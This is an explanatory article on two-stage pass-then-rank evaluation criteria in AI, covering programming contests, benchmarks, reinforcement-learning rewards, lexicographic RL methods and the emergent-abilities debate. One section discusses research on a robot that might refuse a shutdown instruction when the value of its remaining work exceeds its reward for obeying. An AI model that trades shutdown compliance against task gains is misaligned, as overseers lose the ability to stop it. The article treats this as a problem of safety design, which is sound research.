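# Pass/fail first, continuous score second: what AI systems learn from two-stage evaluation criteria

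## What a pass-then-rank criterion is and where it is used

A pass-then-rank criterion is a rule for comparing candidates in two stages. The first stage is a pass/fail test, and any candidate that passes ranks above any that fails. The second stage orders the candidates that passed by a continuous quantity, such as error, length or running time. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order because dictionaries order words in a similar way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

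Pass-then-rank criteria are common in artificial intelligence because people often have both a requirement and a preference for what a program does. For example, a sorting program must put a list in the right order, and its speed counts only if it does. Researchers use these criteria to measure AI systems, engineers use them to train the systems, and companies use similar ones to decide which system to release.

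The pass/fail test is called the gate, and the continuous score that ranks the passing candidates is called the tiebreak. Many gates are based on a continuous quantity of their own, and the value at which the result switches from fail to pass is called the pass mark.

Suppose four programs forecast a city's electricity demand. To pass the gate, a program must finish within 60 seconds. The tiebreak is the average forecasting error. The table gives each program's rank under four rules. The weighted sum is the error plus 4 points if the program finishes late. An equals sign marks a tie.

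| Program | Time | Gate | Error | Pass, then error | Error alone | Weighted sum | Pass/fail alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 41 s | pass | 8% | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1= |
| B | 55 s | pass | 3% | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1= |
| C | 63 s | fail | 2% | 3= | 1 | 2 | 3= |
| D | 140 s | fail | 6% | 3= | 3 | 4 | 3= |

Program C is the most accurate of the four but finishes three seconds late. It ranks first by error alone and second in the weighted sum, ahead of A, because its accuracy offsets most of its lateness. Under pass-then-rank, it ties for last with a program that took more than twice the allowed time.

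Whether that is unfair to C depends on the deadline. If the forecast feeds an auction that closes at a fixed second, a late forecast is worthless and the strict rule is right. If it feeds next month's maintenance plan, a three-second delay doesn't matter and C is the best program. Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, argue more generally that a weighted sum lets gains elsewhere offset any shortfall, and that some requirements should not work that way. In their example, leaking private data is unacceptable even when the answer containing it is helpful.

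The gate also has little effect unless it measures something other than the tiebreak. If the gate here had been "error below 5%", the two-stage rule would have produced the same order as error alone, except that the two failures would have tied.

### Real cases

The International Collegiate Programming Contest, a competition for university teams, is a clear example of a pass-then-rank criterion. Judges accept or reject each submitted program as a whole. The contest ranks teams by the most problems solved, then by the least total time, then by the earliest final accepted submission. Each solved problem adds to a team's total the minutes from the start of the contest to the first accepted submission, plus 20 minutes for every earlier rejected submission on that problem, except those rejected for compilation errors. Unsolved problems add no time.

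The number of problems solved takes strict priority over total time. In the 2025 World Finals, according to the contest archive CPHOF, Beijing Jiaotong University came third with ten problems solved in a total time of 1,425 minutes, and Tsinghua University came fourth with nine in 865. Tsinghua's lower time helped it only against other teams that solved nine, such as Peking University, which had a total of 887 minutes. When many candidates tie at the first stage, the tiebreak determines nearly all of the ranking. On the programming forum Codeforces, a poster named chenjb complained that the team in fourth place, which won a gold medal, and the team in seventeenth, which won no medal, had solved the same number of problems and almost the same ones. Below the medals, ICPC drops the tiebreak, and teams that solved the same number of problems share a place. The rule is lexicographic, although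 its first stage is a count of passes rather than a single pass.

Contests for GPU kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic of AI on graphics processors, use a single pass/fail gate. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a strict pass-then-rank contest in which the developer community GPU MODE ranked entries by speed only if they had passed every accuracy check.

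Most training speed contests also use pass-then-rank criteria, at least on any single task. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* gives the pass marks for MLPerf Training, which times how long a computer takes to train a model to a set quality, for instance 75.90% correct on a standard image test. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a community contest, entrants train a small language model until its loss (its prediction error on held-out text) reaches 3.28, in as few seconds or training steps as they can. A research task in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) uses the step-counting version and combines both stages into one score. A run that reaches the target is scored by its step count, and a run that never does gets a penalty score above 7,000, against a baseline of 3,325 steps.

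Exact-match benchmarks have a pass/fail test but no continuous score to break ties. In *Grid-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict how a grid of values changes, the main score is 1 if every cell equals the reference and 0 otherwise. An answer with one wrong cell gets the same 0 as an answer with hundreds, so the benchmark also reports the share of correct cells separately. Passing can also depend on formatting. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) rechecked answers to a set of grid puzzles and found that some correct grids had been marked wrong because the model had put brackets around the rows or used commas as separators.

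Release decisions follow a similar rule, which is to release the most capable model among those that are safe enough. This is strictly lexicographic only as long as nobody lets a large gain in usefulness excuse a narrow safety fail, and nobody moves the pass mark after seeing the result.

### One gate per item or one gate for the whole

Most AI benchmarks also only resemble the strict rule, usually because of where designers apply the gate. In a benchmark that may contain hundreds of items, they can apply a gate to each item and average the results, or apply one gate to the whole system and require it to pass every item.

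*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combines correctness and speed into a single score to compare models that write a few very fast correct kernels with models that write many slow ones. The score, fast<sub>p</sub>, is the fraction of tasks on which the model's kernel is correct and more than *p* times as fast as the standard version. Incorrect kernels never count, but the ranking of models is not lexicographic, because a model with fewer correct kernels can rank higher. With *p* set to 1, a model that gets 40 of 100 kernels right, all of them faster than the standard, scores 40%, while a model that gets all 100 right, 30 of them faster, scores 30%. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) reports correctness and speed separately. For example, Gemini 3 Flash was correct on 99.0% of the middle-level tasks, but its correct kernels ran at 0.65 times the baseline's speed.

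AlgoPerf, a benchmark of training algorithms, works similarly. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, timed 13 submissions on nine training tasks, each with its own quality target, and combined the times into one score. A submission that misses a target gets nothing for that task, however close it came, but it can make up the loss on other tasks. The overall winner reached only six of the nine targets. The ranking depended a good deal on the targets. When the researchers eased every target by 12%, a version of the algorithm Muon rose from sixth place to first. The game benchmark ARC-AGI-3 also uses this kind of criterion. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores each completed level by how few actions it took, then averages over levels.

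A gate on the whole system leaves no room for making up. GPU MODE's contest checked each entry on 22 test cases and then on 12 more, and a single rejected output kept the entry out of the ranking. If an entry had a 99% chance of passing each of those 34 checks, and the checks were independent, it would clear all of them about 71% of the time. The averaged version of the same test would give that entry a steady 99%. (Real checks are rarely independent, so 71% is only a guide.)

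### What does the optimizing

A ranking rule affects a system only when somebody acts on the ranks. An optimizer is any process that changes or chooses systems by their score. In a contest, the entrants are the optimizers, and Pavão, in *How to judge a competition*, describes the metric as producing "the value that everybody is trying to optimize". Pavão adds that the final order of methods is usually very sensitive to which metric the organizers pick.

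Gradient training, the basic optimizer of modern AI, adjusts a model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, in small steps that each lower an error. This requires an error that changes when the weights change slightly. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves a fail a fail, so plain gradient training replaces the pass/fail result with a continuous stand-in. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by changing how likely each output is, and needs only a score for every finished output. Evolutionary search makes altered copies of good candidates, scores the copies and keeps the best.

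People also act as optimizers when they pick the best candidate, and some now hand this work to AI agents. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two coding agents that made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks and reduced the speedrun's step count to 2,930, from a human baseline of 2,990. The kernel experiments in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) combined training with selection. The researchers trained a model on GPU MODE's correctness check and timing, then timed each selected kernel three times and submitted the one with the lowest average time.

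Engineers also use "optimizer" more narrowly to mean the update formula in gradient training, such as Muon or AdamW. "Training algorithm" is a less ambiguous name for these formulas.

### How reinforcement learning turns scores into behavior

A language model writes by drawing one token (a word or part of a word) after another according to probabilities, so the same question gets different answers on different attempts. Technical papers call each attempt a rollout. Reinforcement learning makes use of the differences between attempts.

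In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a typical procedure to train models to write code. The model made 16 attempts at each programming problem, and the researchers ran every program on the problem's tests and gave it a reward. The simplest version was a binary reward of 1 for passing all the tests and 0 otherwise. They then compared each reward with the average for that problem and adjusted the model's weights to make above-average attempts more likely and below-average attempts less likely. Each adjustment used 1,024 attempts across 64 problems, and a full training run had 768 adjustments.

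The comparison has a formula. It comes from a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and its result is the group-relative advantage. For attempt *i* with reward $r_i$,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean reward of the attempts on that problem and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around the mean. In practice programmers add a tiny constant to $\sigma$ to avoid dividing by zero.

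If only one of four attempts at a problem passes, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The passing attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.73, and each failing attempt gets about −0.58. Training makes every token of the passing program more likely and every token of the three failing programs less likely. Because all tokens in an attempt share one advantage, the correct lines of a nearly correct program become less likely along with the line that broke it.

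The sign of the advantage matters more than its exact size. Li and colleagues also used a variant that subtracts the mean of the *other* attempts and skips the division. In this example it gives +1 and −0.33, so training still makes the same attempts more likely and the others less likely.

An attempt's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the rest of the group. A reward of 0.5 produces a positive advantage if the other attempts got 0.2, and a negative one if they got 0.8. If all four attempts pass, or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem in that round. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by $\sigma$ has the side effect of enlarging the advantages on problems where nearly every attempt passes or nearly every attempt fails. The lone success received +1.73, but if two of the four attempts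 had passed, each success would have received +1.00.

Engineers can build a pass-then-rank criterion into the reward. *KernelZero* (2026) trains a model to write GPU kernels and measures each kernel's speed only after it passes a correctness check.

### Three questions to ask of a criterion

A pass-then-rank criterion can affect what people believe about AI systems, what the systems learn, and which systems people use. It can have one of these effects without the others. For example, a benchmark can mislead its readers even if nobody trains a model on it, and a criterion used as a reward can shape a model even if nobody publishes the model's scores.

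A reader who sees only the pass/fail column of the forecasting table cannot tell program C from program D. If C's running time falls by three seconds, that reader will see a sudden success.

If the four programs were attempts in one group with a binary reward, A and B would each get +1, and C and D would each get −1. Training would discourage the near miss as much as the hopeless case, and would encourage A, with its 8% error, as much as B.

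The criterion selects B from these four candidates. Among ten thousand candidates, the winner could also be one that barely passed the gate or one that should have failed it.

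## The mathematics of strict priority: weighted sums, ties and slack

In the forecasting example, a penalty of 4 points for lateness left the late program C ahead of the punctual program A. C's error is 6 points lower than A's, so any penalty above 6 points puts A ahead. If errors never exceed 100%, a penalty above 100 points puts every punctual program ahead of every late one. For a single pass/fail test, strict priority is therefore nearly the same as a weighted sum with a large enough weight. This is no longer true when the first quantity is continuous, such as the probability that a trained model passes a test.

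### When one number can represent strict priority

Give each candidate two scores, $x_1$ and $x_2$, where higher is better. The lexicographic order ranks candidate $x$ above candidate $y$ if

$$x_1 > y_1, \quad \text{or} \quad x_1 = y_1 \ \text{and} \ x_2 > y_2.$$

With more than two scores, the first score on which the candidates differ decides. (If $x_1$ is a pass/fail result, this definition also sorts the failures by their second score, while a pass-then-rank criterion leaves them tied.)

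A utility function combines the two scores into a single number that ranks the candidates in the same order. Suppose different values of $x_1$ are at least $\delta$ apart and $x_2$ lies in a range of width $B$. Then $w x_1 + x_2$ is a utility function for the lexicographic order whenever $w\delta > B$, because any lead on the first score outweighs the largest possible deficit on the second. For a pass/fail test, $\delta$ is 1, so with a tiebreak between 0 and 1 any weight above 1 is enough. If $x_1$ is instead a pass rate rounded to the nearest thousandth, the same tiebreak requires a weight above 1,000, and rounding to the nearest millionth requires a weight above 1,000,000. The required weight grows without limit as the steps approach zero.

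The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no utility function, whether a weighted sum or something more complicated, represents the lexicographic order when both scores are continuous. Dean gives a short proof in *Utility Maximization 2*, a set of lecture notes. Suppose such a function $u$ exists. For any value $a$ of the first score, $(a, 2)$ beats $(a, 1)$, so $u(a,2)$ is greater than $u(a,1)$ and there is an interval between them on the number line. For any larger value $b$, even $(b, 1)$ beats $(a, 2)$, so $b$'s interval lies entirely above $a$'s. Every real number therefore has its own interval, and no two intervals overlap. Each interval contains at least one fraction, so every real number would have a fraction of its own. Fractions can be numbered first, second, third and so on, so the real numbers could be too, which is impossible.

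Computers store only finitely many values, so in software some utility function can always represent strict priority, but rounding may make it useless. The 32-bit numbers common in AI training hold about seven significant digits, so adding a quality score between 0 and 1 to a term of a hundred million leaves the total unchanged.

A weight on a simple yes/no requirement can also be too small if the second quantity has no upper limit. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study a robot that helps a person with tasks and must shut down when told to. They first add a fixed bonus for obeying the shutdown instruction to the value of the robot's work. The robot obeys as long as the bonus exceeds anything it could gain from the work by disobeying. That potential gain increases with the number of tasks,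 so the bonus must too, and the designer may not know the number in advance. An infinite bonus doesn't solve this, because every obedient action would then be worth infinity and the robot could no longer tell good work from bad. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the designer should score obedience and work separately and compare the scores lexicographically.

### Strict for attempts, a trade-off for policies

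Suppose an engineer trains a model to write programs and rewards each attempt with

$$r = c\,(1 + 0.1q),$$

where $c$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and $q$ is the program's quality, between 0 and 1. (The quality bonus is a conditioned reward, one that the engineer pays only on a pass.) A failing attempt earns 0 and a passing attempt earns between 1 and 1.1, so the reward is an exact pass-then-rank criterion for attempts.

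Training, however, adjusts the model's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it produces its various outputs, and it raises the *average* reward. If a policy passes with probability $p$, and its passing attempts have average quality $\bar q$, its average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = p\,(1 + 0.1\bar q).$$

A policy that passes 90% of the time with perfect quality earns an average reward of 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.990. A policy that passes 93% of the time with quality 0.2 earns 0.93 × 1.02 = 0.949, so the policy that fails more often earns more. The first policy might use a fast but delicate method and the second a plain one. Every working program still outranks every failed one, but the model has to choose a method before anyone knows which programs will pass. At that point, the gain in quality outweighs three extra failures per hundred programs.

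A smaller bonus changes the exchange rate but does not remove it. The table shows each policy's average reward for three bonus sizes.

| Bonus for perfect quality | Passes 90%, quality 1 | Passes 93%, quality 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.949 |
| 0.042 | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| 0.01 | 0.909 | 0.932 |

With a bonus of 0.01, the more reliable policy scores higher in this comparison, but it would still score lower than a policy that passes 92.5% of the time with perfect quality, which earns 0.934. In general, with a bonus of $b$, raising quality from 0 to 1 makes up for losing a fraction $b/(1+b)$ of the passes. This fraction is about 9% for a bonus of 0.1 and about 1% for a bonus of 0.01.

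The cause is the same as in Debreu's result. For a single attempt, the pass/fail result is 0 or 1, so a modest weight is enough to rank every pass above every fail. For a policy, the corresponding quantity is the probability of passing, which can change by arbitrarily small amounts, so no finite weight guarantees strict priority. A reward that ranks every pass above every fail can therefore still favor a model that gives up some reliability for quality. How much that matters depends on how much harm a failure does. Someone who can see that a program failed and run the model again loses a little time, while someone who deploys the program unchecked may lose much more.

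### Exact ties and slack

Applying the priority to the pass probability $p$ itself overcorrects. This rule ranks policies by $p$ and uses quality only to break ties. A policy that passes 93.00% of the time now beats one that passes 92.99% of the time, no matter how much worse its quality is. Two policies almost never have exactly equal probabilities, so quality almost never affects the choice.

Measurement noise makes exact ties even rarer. Suppose two policies each have a true pass rate of 90%, and an engineer tests each on 1,000 independent attempts. The chance that they pass the same number is about 3%. The other 97% of the time, the winner is decided by chance, regardless of quality. Ties are common only at the extremes, for instance when a task is so easy that many policies always pass it.

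The usual remedy is slack, a stated amount of the first objective that the optimizer may give up for the sake of the second. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define it over policies. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the average first and second rewards of policy $\pi$. With slack $\varepsilon$, the acceptable policies are

$$\Pi_1 = \{\pi : \max_{\pi'} J_1(\pi') - J_1(\pi) \le \varepsilon\},$$

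and the best policy is the member of $\Pi_1$ with the highest $J_2$. If the best achievable pass probability is 93%, a slack of 5 percentage points admits the policy that passes 90% of the time, and its better quality wins. A slack of 2 points excludes it.

The definition measures every policy against the best one. If an engineer instead compared policies in pairs and treated any two with pass rates within 3 points as tied, there might be no best policy. For example, suppose three policies pass 93%, 91% and 89% of the time, with quality scores of 0.2, 0.6 and 1. The second beats the first on quality and the third beats the second on quality, but the first beats the third on pass rate.

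Slack lets the tiebreak affect the result again, but it requires choosing an exchange rate between reliability and quality, which strict priority was meant to avoid. Any improvement in quality, however slight, justifies a loss of reliability within the slack, but no improvement justifies a larger loss. A weighted sum, by contrast, applies roughly the same exchange rate throughout.

Designers can also state the allowance as a fixed threshold. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference with a journey, where "at most 20% slower than the fastest I could" is slack and "in 30 minutes" is a threshold. A threshold is a pass mark, and their ordering treats all values above it as equal. Below it, higher values still rank higher, whereas an ordinary pass/fail gate treats all failures as equal.

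### Learning a lexicographic policy

This defines the best policy but doesn't give a way to find it. Finding it is hard because a policy makes many decisions in a row, while the priority applies to their combined result.

Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, handles sequences of actions with a table that estimates the total future reward from taking each action in each situation. It updates each entry to the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the value of the best next action, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. This works because the optimal values satisfy an equation of the same form, the Bellman equation.

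Zoltán Gábor, Zsolt Kalmár and Csaba Szepesvári adapted the method to priorities in 1998. Their algorithm, thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, keeps a table of values for each objective and clips them at that objective's threshold. It treats all actions that reach the threshold as equally good and uses the next objective to choose among them.

Clipping values at the threshold corrupts the updates. Suppose the threshold is 1, the discount factor is 0.9, an action brings no immediate reward, and the best next action is worth 5. The action's true value is 4.5, which is above the threshold. But the table has clipped the 5 to 1, so the update gives 0.9 and the algorithm marks a good action as unsatisfactory. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Czarnecki, 2018), which trains a simulated car to put safety before traffic rules and comfort, notes that the resulting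 policies "can be arbitrarily bad". It also calculates how accurate a neural network must be to avoid adding further bias. If a collision gives a reward of −1, the threshold is −0.5 and the discount factor is 0.99, the network's errors must stay below about 0.005.

A second fault would remain even with perfect arithmetic. Q-learning assumes that the right action depends only on the current situation, which is called the Markov property. A threshold on a whole journey breaks that assumption. Suppose a driver has to arrive within thirty minutes and is at a junction ten minutes from the destination. A five-minute detour is fine if the driver set out ten minutes ago, but not if the driver set out eighteen minutes ago. A table that records only the car's position has the same entry for both cases, so the entry for the detour cannot be correct in both. Recording the elapsed time as well solves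 this but makes the table much larger.

Li and Czarnecki removed the clipping. Their version learns the ordinary values and accepts any action whose value is within a slack of the best currently available action. Tercan and Prabhu use a small maze to show how this can also fail. The agent earns a reward of 1 at the goal, and its second objective is to avoid penalty squares. The direct route takes two steps but crosses a penalty square, while a detour that avoids penalties takes four. With a discount factor of 0.99, the detour lowers the value of the first step by about 0.02, so the slack must be at least that large to allow it. Next to the goal, waiting for one step lowers the value by only 0.01. Any slack that allows the detour therefore also allows waiting, and the agent may wait at every step and never reach the goal. In this maze, a single slack can work only if the discount factor is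 below about 0.62, but practitioners normally set it close to 1.

Slack granted at every step adds up, which is a problem when the designer cares about the total. With a slack of $\varepsilon$ per step, the total loss can reach $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. In the maze, that is 0.02/0.01 = 2, twice the reward for reaching the goal.

Kyle Wray and colleagues had already worked out, for a related method, how small the slack at each step must be to guarantee the intended total. But Tercan and Prabhu note that those limits are usually too tight to leave room for what the user wants. Their alternative adjusts the policy directly instead of using value tables. It improves the most important objective that is still below its threshold, and allows only changes that should not reduce the objectives above it. In two maze tasks of a kind that the thresholded method never solves, it found a policy with 90%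 success in seven of ten runs and in four of ten, which is better but still unreliable.

Skalse and colleagues give the strongest guarantees. They prove that a slack-based version of Q-learning converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if there are finitely many situations and actions, the learner tries every action in every situation infinitely often, and the slack is positive but smaller than the smallest gap between the values of any two actions. Taken literally, the last condition rules out exact ties, but the proof still works if gaps of zero are ignored. The slack has a more modest purpose here than in the maze, which is to absorb noise. While the algorithm is learning, its estimates for two equally good actions will differ slightly, and without slack it would discard one of them. This can also happen if the slack shrinks over time faster than the estimates settle.

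Nobody knows the smallest gap before training, so Skalse and colleagues also prove a weaker result that holds for any slack. In the long run, neither of the first two objectives falls more than $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ below its value under a lexicographically optimal policy. No similar bound holds for a third objective. These theorems cover strict priority with a small allowance for noise, so they do not help a designer who wants to give up a meaningful amount of the first objective. Tercan and Prabhu set the approach aside for that reason.

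Once a slack has sorted actions into acceptable and unacceptable, the first objective is a pass/fail gate again, and a single number can represent the whole order. Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023) construct such a number for simulated robots in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*. Their reward is the reward for the least important task, plus 0 if the action is within the slack or minus infinity if it is outside. This avoids the problem with Benavoli and colleagues' infinite bonus, because acceptable actions keep finite scores and remain comparable.

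### Constrained optimization as the rival

Many engineers would skip lexicographic methods and set a constraint: maximize quality, subject to a pass probability of at least $k$. The standard technique combines the two in a formula called a Lagrangian,

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_2(\pi) + \lambda\,(J_1(\pi) - k).$$

This is a weighted sum whose weight $\lambda$ changes during training. While the policy falls short of $k$, the algorithm raises $\lambda$, so the first objective counts for more. When the policy exceeds $k$, the algorithm lowers $\lambda$ toward zero. The engineer therefore only has to choose $k$. Suppose $k$ is 92%, and the choice is again between passing 90% of the time with quality 1 and passing 93% of the time with quality 0.2. The more reliable policy has the higher $L$ once $\lambda$ exceeds about 27.

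Choosing the threshold $k$, here 92%, may be difficult. If no policy can reach $k$, then $\lambda$ rises without limit. If $k$ is too low, the optimizer will give up any performance above it to improve quality. A lexicographic method sets its threshold relative to the best value it can reach, which is why Skalse and colleagues recommend it to designers who want a system to be as safe as possible but don't know how safe that is. The two approaches overlap in practice, since one of Skalse and colleagues' algorithms is Lagrangian. It learns how high the first objective can go, then uses that level, less a small slack, as the constraint while it improves the second.

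Rietz and colleagues object that constrained methods still trade the objectives against each other. During training they do, because at any moment the algorithm is maximizing a weighted sum. Skalse and colleagues promise a safe policy only at the end of training.

Skalse and colleagues compared three lexicographic algorithms with three constrained ones on simulated tasks, running each ten times. In a grid world with unsafe squares, where a random push moved the agent on a tenth of its steps, two of the lexicographic algorithms earned the most reward and were about as safe as the better constrained ones. The third, based on Q-learning, was the safest but earned no reward. In a task that simulated driving through a busy intersection, every algorithm collided about as often as a random driver, but all still learned to collect more reward for reaching the destination. The researchers describe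 this as failing gracefully, though a designer who put safety first might prefer that the car not drive at all.

### The case for strict priority, and the problem of tiny risks

Weighted sums have problems too. Tercan and Prabhu observe that objectives often come in units with no natural exchange rate, such as money, time and carbon emissions, and that choosing weights takes a lot of preliminary work. An order of importance and a few thresholds are easier to state. Some reasonable compromises also never win, whatever the weights. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on two objectives. One of the extreme policies always has a higher weighted sum than the balanced one. A rule that requires at least 3 on the first objective and then maximizes the second picks (4, 4).

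Zhou and colleagues make the more basic argument that gains elsewhere should not make up for breaching some requirements. If a robot must shut down when told to, giving shutdown any finite weight implies that some amount of useful work would justify refusing.

The main objection, which Benavoli and colleagues raise themselves, concerns uncertainty. Driving always carries some chance of killing someone, so a robot that gives "do not kill" strict priority over everything else could not drive to fetch a coffee. In terms of rewards, if killing someone scores minus infinity, any action with a nonzero chance of it also has an average score of minus infinity. A one-in-a-billion risk then counts as much as a certainty. The first objective rules out every action that carries any risk or, if all of them do, cannot rank them. The safest agent in the grid world, which earned no reward, may be a mild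 case of the same problem.

In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) argues that every way of applying lexical priority to risky actions is unattractive. Refusing all risk of a violation forbids nearly everything, while applying the priority only when a violation is certain means it almost never applies. The third option is to set a risk threshold and ignore anything below it. Huemer objects that a threshold can allow two actions separately but forbid them together. If the threshold is 1% and two independent actions each carry a risk of 0.9%, each is permissible, but the risk of doing both is about 1.8%. Huemer's main example is a criminal court. A court that demands absolute certainty can never convict anyone, but one that demands less will almost certainly punish innocent people over enough trials.

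The philosophical dispute is not settled. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that theories with strict priorities can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations. Benavoli and colleagues offer a narrower defense for AI design. They think strict priority suits the shutdown instruction because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences, for example by having a qualified pilot ready when an autopilot switches off. Their argument is persuasive as long as the robot either obeys or doesn't, as in their model. If its actions only change the probability that it will shut down when told, the first-priority quantity is continuous again, and the robot would have to give up any amount of useful work for the slightest increase in that probability.

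A risk threshold is the workable option for most systems, and Huemer's objection then becomes a practical question of what the threshold covers. The maze agent went wrong because each step of waiting was acceptable but the total was not. A limit on the whole journey would have prevented that, but risk also accumulates across journeys. If each trip by a self-driving car carries an independent one-in-a-million risk of a fatal crash, a fleet that makes a million trips has a 63% chance of at least one fatal crash.

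## How a pass mark changes what a measurement shows

The arithmetic of the self-driving fleet also explains why exact-match scores can rise suddenly. Suppose an answer has $L$ parts, such as the digits of a sum, and a model gets each part right with independent probability $p$. Exact match gives the answer 1 only if every part is right, so the model's average score is

$$\text{exact match} = p^L.$$

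| Chance of getting each part right | Average errors in 10 parts | Exact match, 10 parts | Exact match, 30 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.11 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

Removing one error raises the exact-match score more when fewer errors remain. With ten parts, reducing the average from five errors to four raises the score from 0.1% to 0.6%, while reducing it from one to zero raises the score from 35% to 100%. Someone who sees only the exact-match score will probably miss the first improvement and may mistake the second for a breakthrough.

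The longer the answer, the lower a model's error rate per part must be before its pass rate rises. For an answer with $L$ parts, a model passes half the time when that error rate is about $0.7/L$, which is 7% for ten parts and 0.7% for a hundred.

Researchers usually plot scores against model size, and loss tends to fall smoothly as models grow. Suppose the loss per part halves with every tenfold increase in size, from 0.8 for the smallest of five models to 0.05 for the largest. Since $p = e^{-\text{loss}}$, the five models get 45%, 67%, 82%, 90% and 95% of the parts right. Their exact-match scores on ten-part answers are 0.03%, 2%, 14%, 37% and 61%. The share of correct parts grows fastest between the two smallest models, where exact match hardly changes.

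Real errors are not independent. A model that forgets to carry a digit may get several digits wrong together, and then more answers are perfect than $p^L$ predicts. Differences in difficulty have a similar effect. If a model gets every part right on the easier half of the questions and 80% of the parts right on the harder half, it averages 90% but scores 55% on exact match, instead of the 35% the formula predicts. The formula therefore predicts the shape of the curve better than any particular score.

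Small test sets make the rise look sharper still. A model with $p = 0.5$ solves about one ten-part question in a thousand. On a test of 100 questions, it has a 91% chance of scoring zero, which would make it look the same as a model that never succeeds. It would almost certainly solve some questions on a test of 10,000.

### The debate over emergent abilities

In 2022, Jason Wei, Yi Tay, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues drew attention to sudden rises of this kind in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large models have it. On many tasks, scores stayed near chance over a range of model sizes and then climbed steeply. Safety researchers worried that a dangerous ability might appear in the same way, without any sign of it in smaller models.

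In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) proposed that most of the sudden jumps in ability seen in larger language models came from the scoring. They had models from the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Under exact match, which credits only fully correct answers, scores on answers of four or five digits jumped at the largest model size. They then scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. By that measure, the models improved smoothly with size.

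They also generated more test questions. With the larger test sets, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match, and scores fell with answer length roughly as $p^L$ predicts.

The choice of models also contributed to the effect. OpenAI offered only four sizes, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters (adjustable weights), so nobody could see how performance changed across the 26-fold gap between the two largest.

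Schaeffer and colleagues used published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, to study models they could not query. Two of its 39 preferred metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. A model that assigns 34% to the correct option and 35% to another option scores 0, but it would score 1 if the two figures were swapped.

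The 92% is weaker evidence than it seems without a base rate. If most BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics, most claimed jumps would involve them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues provide better evidence with a direct test on LaMDA, a family of Google models. They took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped and used the Brier score instead, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score is based on the squared difference between the probabilities a model assigns and the correct answer.

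The researchers then deliberately created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and reconstruct it, and found that the average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images with an error below a chosen pass mark, an "ability" suddenly appeared. Networks that classified handwritten characters showed a similar jump when the researchers counted a set as correct only if every character in it was right.

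These experiments prove that a metric alone can create a jump, but they can't establish that one created any particular jump in a language model. Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that they do not rule out real emergent abilities.

More recent models show the same effect. Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, asked several current language models for structured answers with multiple fields. Exact match stayed near zero until one system passed, while a graded score rose smoothly across the models. They also calculated how much larger a model must be to pass a stricter test. If the chance of an error in one field falls in proportion to $1/\lambda^{\alpha}$ as the model's scale $\lambda$ grows, requiring $k$ correct fields instead of one multiplies the scale needed by $k^{1/\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, an answer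 with four fields needs a model 16 times as large.

Wei defends the idea of emergence in the blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. Wei accepts that some jumps become smooth under another metric but objects that people often care about exact match. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but partial credit for it would be arbitrary and would show little about whether the model can add.

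A user who needs ten correct digits gets much more from a model with $p = 0.99$ than from one with $p = 0.9$. This is a good reason to report exact match, but it does not answer the claim about what causes the jump, because the sudden gain in usefulness is real but happened without any sudden change in the model.

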